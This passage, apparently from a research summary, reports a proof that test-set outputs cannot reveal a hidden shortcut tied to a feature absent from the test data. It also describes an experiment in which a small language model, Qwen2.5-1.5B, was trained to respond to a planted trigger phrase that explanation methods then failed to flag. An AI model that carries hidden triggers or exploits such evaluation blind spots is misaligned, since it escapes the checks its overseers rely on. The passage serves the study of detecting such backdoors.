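Shakhovska and colleagues also prove that test results cannot reveal some hidden shortcuts. For example, two models may be identical except that one gives a large weight to a feature that is always zero in the test data. Their outputs on those data are the same, so no measure of accuracy, confidence or calibration can distinguish them. In a simulation, the accuracy of the model with the large weight fell from 82% to 41% when the feature became active. The proof covers only what a developer can learn from the outputs before conditions change,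 so a distance score might still detect the unfamiliar feature when it appears.

Explanations can also miss a hidden shortcut. In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to respond to a planted phrase, then computed explanations for its outputs on ordinary messages. Those messages didn't contain the phrase, so it received almost no attribution, even though adding it could change the model's output nearly every time.
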